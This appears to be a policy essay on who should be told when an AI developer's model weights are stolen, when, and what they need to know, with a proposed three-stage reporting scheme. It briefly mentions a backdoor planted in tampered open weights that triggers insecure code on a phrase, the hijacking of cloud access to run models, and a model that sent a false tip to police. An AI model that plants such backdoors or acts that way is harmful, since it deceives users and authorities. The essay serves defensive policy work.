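An early notice of stolen weights may allow its recipients to stop the copy on its way to the thief, make it harder to run, or prepare for what the model could do. Which of these is possible depends on who receives the notice and when. Nobody can disable the copy the way a certificate authority can revoke the certificate for a stolen key.

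| Recipient | What it can do | When it needs to hear | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police and intelligence agencies | Interrupt the transfer, save evidence, trace the thief | Within hours for a transfer, days for evidence | Where the data went, and the accounts and addresses used |
| Cloud and hosting firms | Refuse to store or run the copy | Before the thief sets it up, perhaps a day or two | Ways to recognise the files, and suspect accounts |
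| Other developers | Close the same route of attack | Within days | How the thief got in |
| Cyber agencies | Warn likely targets and help them prepare | Within days or weeks | What the model can do without its safeguards |
| The developer's regulator | Check the repairs and the developer's account | Within weeks | The cause, the evidence and what is still unknown |
| The public | Judge the developer, report sightings of the copy, press for better rules | Within months, or at once if people are in danger | Which model, when, and how dangerous it is |

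### While the copy is still moving

Intruders often send stolen files to a rented server first and collect them later. Suppose a thief has put two terabytes of weights on a server with a one-gigabit connection. To move them on, he needs

(2 × 10^12 bytes × 8 bits per byte) / 10^9 bits per second = 16,000 seconds

or just under four and a half hours. The police could ask the server's owner to disconnect it, but a developer that uses up a 24-hour deadline has almost certainly missed the chance. It would be better off with the phone number of an official who can act at night. If the weights are still leaving the developer's own systems, the developer can cut the connection itself. That is worth doing even late, because a model with a large part of its weights missing barely works.

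Tracing the thief can take months, but the evidence may disappear sooner. American investigators can require an internet company to keep its records for 90 days while they seek a warrant, which is no use if the company has already deleted them. An arrest wouldn't recover every copy, but it might show whether the weights went to a criminal, who could sell them, or to a foreign government, which would probably keep them to itself.

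The US Justice Department now has a task force to protect American AI technology against foreign actors and fraudsters, according to Novak in *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*. But developers don't always promise to notify law enforcement. xAI's safety framework says that when the company learns of an imminent threat, it "may notify and cooperate with relevant law enforcement agencies" if it decides this is warranted. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which quotes this passage, scores xAI at 25% for sharing information with governments and other companies, partly because of the word "may".

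### Finding somewhere to run it

A developer can send hosting firms a hash, a short code that is computed from a file but doesn't reveal its contents. A model-sharing site could check every upload against the hash. But changing a single number in the weights changes the hash, so this catches only exact copies. Fingerprinting can catch some altered copies, but the host would have to examine the model, and cloud companies don't normally look inside their customers' files. They could more easily act on a suspect's account name or payment details.

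A thief could also break into somebody else's cloud account to run the stolen weights. Greig describes a similar crime, "LLMjacking", in which criminals hijack a company's access to AI models. Google's investigators saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day, and some victims' bills reached $1 million before anyone cut off the access. A government with its own data centres doesn't need to rent computers, so telling the hosts is mostly a defence against criminals and amateurs.

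### Warning the next victims

An intruder who has broken into one developer may try the same method on another that week. The large developers already have a channel for warning each other. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that covers unauthorised access to frontier models. How the companies use the agreement in practice is unclear.

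*AI Integrity* (2026) criticises the agreement because the government takes no part in it and it gives companies too little legal protection. It proposes a sharing centre with five developers, the main cloud companies and the US security agencies, and an antitrust exemption so that competitors can discuss attacks on their models. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) also supports a dedicated centre and suggests removing names from the reports. With only five developers, that would hide very little, because each of the other four would know it wasn't the victim and the technical details would probably identify the company that was.

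Cyber agencies can reach far more people. In September 2026 the NSA, FBI and CISA publicly warned that six Chinese AI firms were copying the abilities of American models through distillation, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). After a theft of weights, it would be more useful to warn the people the model could harm. If the stolen model is good at finding software flaws, the developer can use its own copy to find the same flaws in widely used programs, and the agencies can help the programs' makers fix them before the thieves exploit them. If the model can help make biological weapons, firms that make DNA to order could screen their customers more strictly.

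This kind of preparation is the best reason to require notice of stolen weights. It is useful even if the thief is never caught or the developer discovers the theft months late, because the stolen copy will still work. The agencies would need the results of tests on the model without its safeguards, since a thief can remove them. Many developers already run such tests.

### Which regulator

A regulator can do little about the thief, but it can check whether the developer has closed the route the thief used, kept its published security promises and given a consistent account of the theft. These checks don't have to happen on the first day.

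The US government hasn't settled which office should receive reports of stolen weights. In October 2026 the White House's AI task force chose Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a process for developers to report breaches and hacks, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The next day three agencies published voluntary guidance, but it mainly covers AI agents that overstep their instructions. Its definitions class the copying of weights by a person as an ordinary cybersecurity incident. Academic proposals can have the same gap. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) explicitly excludes attacks by outsiders on a model.

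Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic's draft federal bill would have developers report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department and would override some state laws on incident reporting. A Senate bill, S. 5601, would send reports to the Pentagon instead. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) reports that large AI contractors would have to disclose known or suspected material incidents, such as the theft of a model, and would have 72 hours to do so if an incident posed an acute national security risk. Unlike the state laws, which have harm thresholds, the Senate bill would cover a theft that caused no visible harm, but only at companies that have or seek Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total.

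### The case for keeping it confidential

Developers readily make public accusations of distillation, which means copying a model by training another on its answers. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that Anthropic accused three Chinese firms of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude, and that OpenAI complained about DeepSeek to a congressional committee in February 2026. Distillation doesn't require a break-in, so these accusations didn't expose a failure to guard the weights. A developer would find it much more embarrassing to announce that its weights had been stolen.

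There are better reasons for secrecy than embarrassment. A thief who learns from a public announcement that the developer has noticed the theft may destroy evidence or move the copy, so investigators have good reason to want silence for the first days or weeks. Publicity could also attract buyers for the stolen copy, or imitators who try the same route. The risk from imitators is easier to manage, since the developer can announce the theft without saying how the thief got in. In the eMudhra case, by contrast, a description of the flaw would have let anyone calculate the keys.

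Publicity may also discourage companies from reporting at all. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that confidential reporting of the kind used in aviation could reduce companies' fear for their reputations. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) adds that companies may report too little if they fear exposing their intellectual property, and proposes varying the detail according to who will read the report. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) similarly proposes giving regulators and trusted evaluators fuller, private reports on how developers use their own models.

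### The case for telling the public

Outsiders can check a public account. In the AI agent incidents described in *Deviant Machines* (2026), data collected by the research group Transluce moved the earliest known activity from May back to March, and possibly to November 2025. The paper argues that nobody can judge the problem from the cases that developers choose to publish. This argument is weaker for stolen weights, because the developer holds most of the evidence. Even so, a former employee or a hosting firm might recognise a false public statement, but couldn't correct one that only a regulator had seen.

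Publicity can also reach victims the developer doesn't know about, but a direct notice is better for those it does. Notion cut its connection to Fireworks and deleted its data there after Fireworks told it about the October break-in. Hoefer describes a case where notice came late. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, but Anthropic didn't notice until late September and told the police in early October. The police complained about the delay, but a private message in July would have given them everything they needed.

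Keeping every report of stolen weights permanently confidential would distort public decisions about security. Surveys such as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) could continue to find no confirmed thefts even after ten had happened, and legislators would decide how much protection to require as if there had been none.

A public accusation can also punish a thief that the police can't arrest. *Dave Banerjee's Shortform* argues that a government would suffer diplomatically if the world knew it had stolen a leading American model. Such a government therefore probably wouldn't publish the weights, the post argues, because the developer could recognise them. Fear of the same diplomatic harm might deter some thefts, but only if governments are willing to name the culprit and have evidence that others believe.

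Most of the arguments for secrecy apply early, while investigators are tracking the thief and the route the thief used is still open. The arguments for publicity don't weaken in the same way, so a rule can address most of the concerns on both sides by requiring confidential notice first and public notice later.

### Three stages

The periods in this design are one reasonable choice among others. The 24-hour limit matches the limit *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests for the most severe AI incidents.

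| Stage | Deadline | Recipient | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential alert | 24 hours after the developer reasonably believes that someone has copied the weights | One government office, which passes it to the police and cyber agencies | Which model, what it can do, where the data went |
| Full report | 30 days after discovery | The regulator, with the method of entry going to other developers as soon as it is known | Cause, evidence, repairs and open questions |
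| Public disclosure | 90 days after discovery, unless an authority extends it | Everyone | Which model, the dates, the general cause and the main dangers |

The hypothetical California developer discovers on 1 March 2027 that an intruder copied its weights on 10 February. It would send the alert by 2 March and the full report by 31 March, and the public would learn of the theft by 30 May. Under the American AI laws, the developer would not have to notify any state until July, after somebody had used the model to make a poison.

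The alert would come 20 days too late to stop the transfer, but it would give the authorities about four months to warn laboratories and chemical suppliers before the police connected the poisoning to the model. Whether the warning prevented the poisoning would depend on the poison. If the ingredients came from a supermarket, it would probably make no difference.

The extension is the part most open to abuse. An intelligence agency can nearly always find a reason to keep a secret, and a government may not want to admit that a rival has stolen a model it relies on. Each extension should therefore last 30 days and be tied to a specific investigation or unrepaired flaw, and after a year a judge should have to approve any more. S. 5601 would add another useful check by requiring the Pentagon to tell two committees of Congress about an acute risk within seven days, so some elected politicians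 would know about it even while public disclosure was delayed.

Confidentiality should also end early if it no longer protects anything. Once someone has posted the weights on a public forum, as happened with LLaMA, the thief and any imitators would learn nothing from an announcement.

### False alarms and busy agencies

A 24-hour deadline will produce mistaken reports. Suppose ten developers each send two false alerts a year, and a real theft happens every two years. The office would receive 40 false alerts for every real one, but only about one report every two and a half weeks, which a few specialists could handle. If developers had to announce each alert publicly, there would be 40 needless scares for every real theft, and perhaps some false accusations against foreign governments.

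The confidential alert and the public announcement therefore need different standards of proof. Reasonable belief is enough for the alert, which the developer can withdraw if the transfer turns out to be a backup. The announcement should wait until the developer has confirmed the theft, or until the 90 days are up and the developer still can't rule out theft.

The volume of alerts inside a developer is a bigger problem. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, warn that staff have to check large numbers of automatic alerts, and that this burden may grow as the systems do. They also cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A reporting office should therefore accept tips from employees and hosting firms as well as developers. But *Infrastructure for AI Agents*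 points out that attackers could send false reports to distract regulators. For example, a thief could falsely report thefts at other developers on the day he steals a model's weights. The office could reduce this risk by giving each developer a secure way to prove its identity and by asking others for evidence.

CISA would struggle to take on this work on top of the reports it expects under CIRCIA. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* shows that Congress was still debating the agency's staff and funding in November 2026. An alert about stolen weights could wait behind hundreds of ransomware reports. These alerts need their own queue and staff who understand AI models, whichever agency employs them. One office should also forward each alert to the others so that companies don't have to file duplicate reports, as they do after a key theft.

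### Protecting the report and the company that files it

A report of stolen weights may describe an open route into the developer's systems or what investigators know about the thief, so the developer should send it through a separate encrypted system rather than by email. The group that stole Microsoft's key in 2023 read the email of American officials, and a similar group could learn from an emailed report that the developer had discovered the theft. The developer should also leave the method of entry out of the first message unless the recipient needs it to act.

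Legal exposure is harder to deal with. Hoefer notes that a candid report may show what engineers knew and which safeguards failed, which helps prevent the next incident but is just as useful to someone suing the company. Thirteen days after OpenAI's announcement about the Hugging Face attack, 15 state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records, and Alabama and California later issued subpoenas, Dempsey reports in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*. Silence wouldn't have spared OpenAI for long, since Hugging Face had already announced the attack. A developer has more to gain from saying nothing when nobody else knows its weights were stolen.

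The White House has made this tension worse by demanding prompt reports in a threatening tone. Its task force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* suggests giving companies that voluntarily report near misses protection from liability or credit for good faith. *Beyond Predictable Paths* points to the EU's aviation rules, which require people to report, treat them fairly when they do, and remove names from the reports. Both ideas were meant to encourage people to share lessons. Full immunity would be much harder to defend after a theft that leads to deaths, because the victims' families may have nobody but the company to sue. Their case would already be difficult because, as Legal 500's *When The Model Becomes The Crime Scene* (2026)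 explains, linking a compromised model to a particular injury requires expert evidence.

A narrower protection would cover only the report, not the underlying facts, as CIRCIA does. Courts can't admit a report filed under CIRCIA as evidence, but a claimant can still obtain the company's logs and internal messages. A rule for weights could do the same, and withdraw the protection from a developer that reports late or misleads the authorities. Developers that report promptly would then be no worse off for having written down what they knew, but careless ones could still lose in court.

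### Old models and open ones

Early notice of a theft is less useful if anyone will soon be able to download an equally capable model. Suppose open models catch up with a stolen one 12 months after the theft. A prompt warning gives the authorities ten months to prepare if the developer discovers the theft after two months, but only two if discovery takes ten. People would need the same preparations against the open model anyway, but when that model is close to release, there is less reason to keep the theft secret or to alert officials outside working hours.

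How the intruder got in still matters when the stolen model is obsolete, because the intruder may be able to reach the new model the same way. For old models, the developer could skip the urgent warnings to likely targets, tell other developers how the intruder got in, and announce the theft as soon as it had closed that route.

If the developer has already published the weights, copying them isn't theft and nobody needs a notice. But versions that customers have adapted, such as those hosted by Fireworks, may contain a company's trade secrets or traces of its private data. If one is stolen, the host should tell the customer within a day or two, but a national security agency would rarely find the notice useful.

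Tampering with open weights is much more urgent than theft. An intruder who replaces the file on a download site could give thousands of users a model with a hidden fault, such as one that writes insecure code when it sees a certain phrase. The right response is immediate public disclosure, including the hash of the genuine file, so that users can check their copies and replace the bad ones. This is something close to revocation, which no other kind of compromised weights allows.
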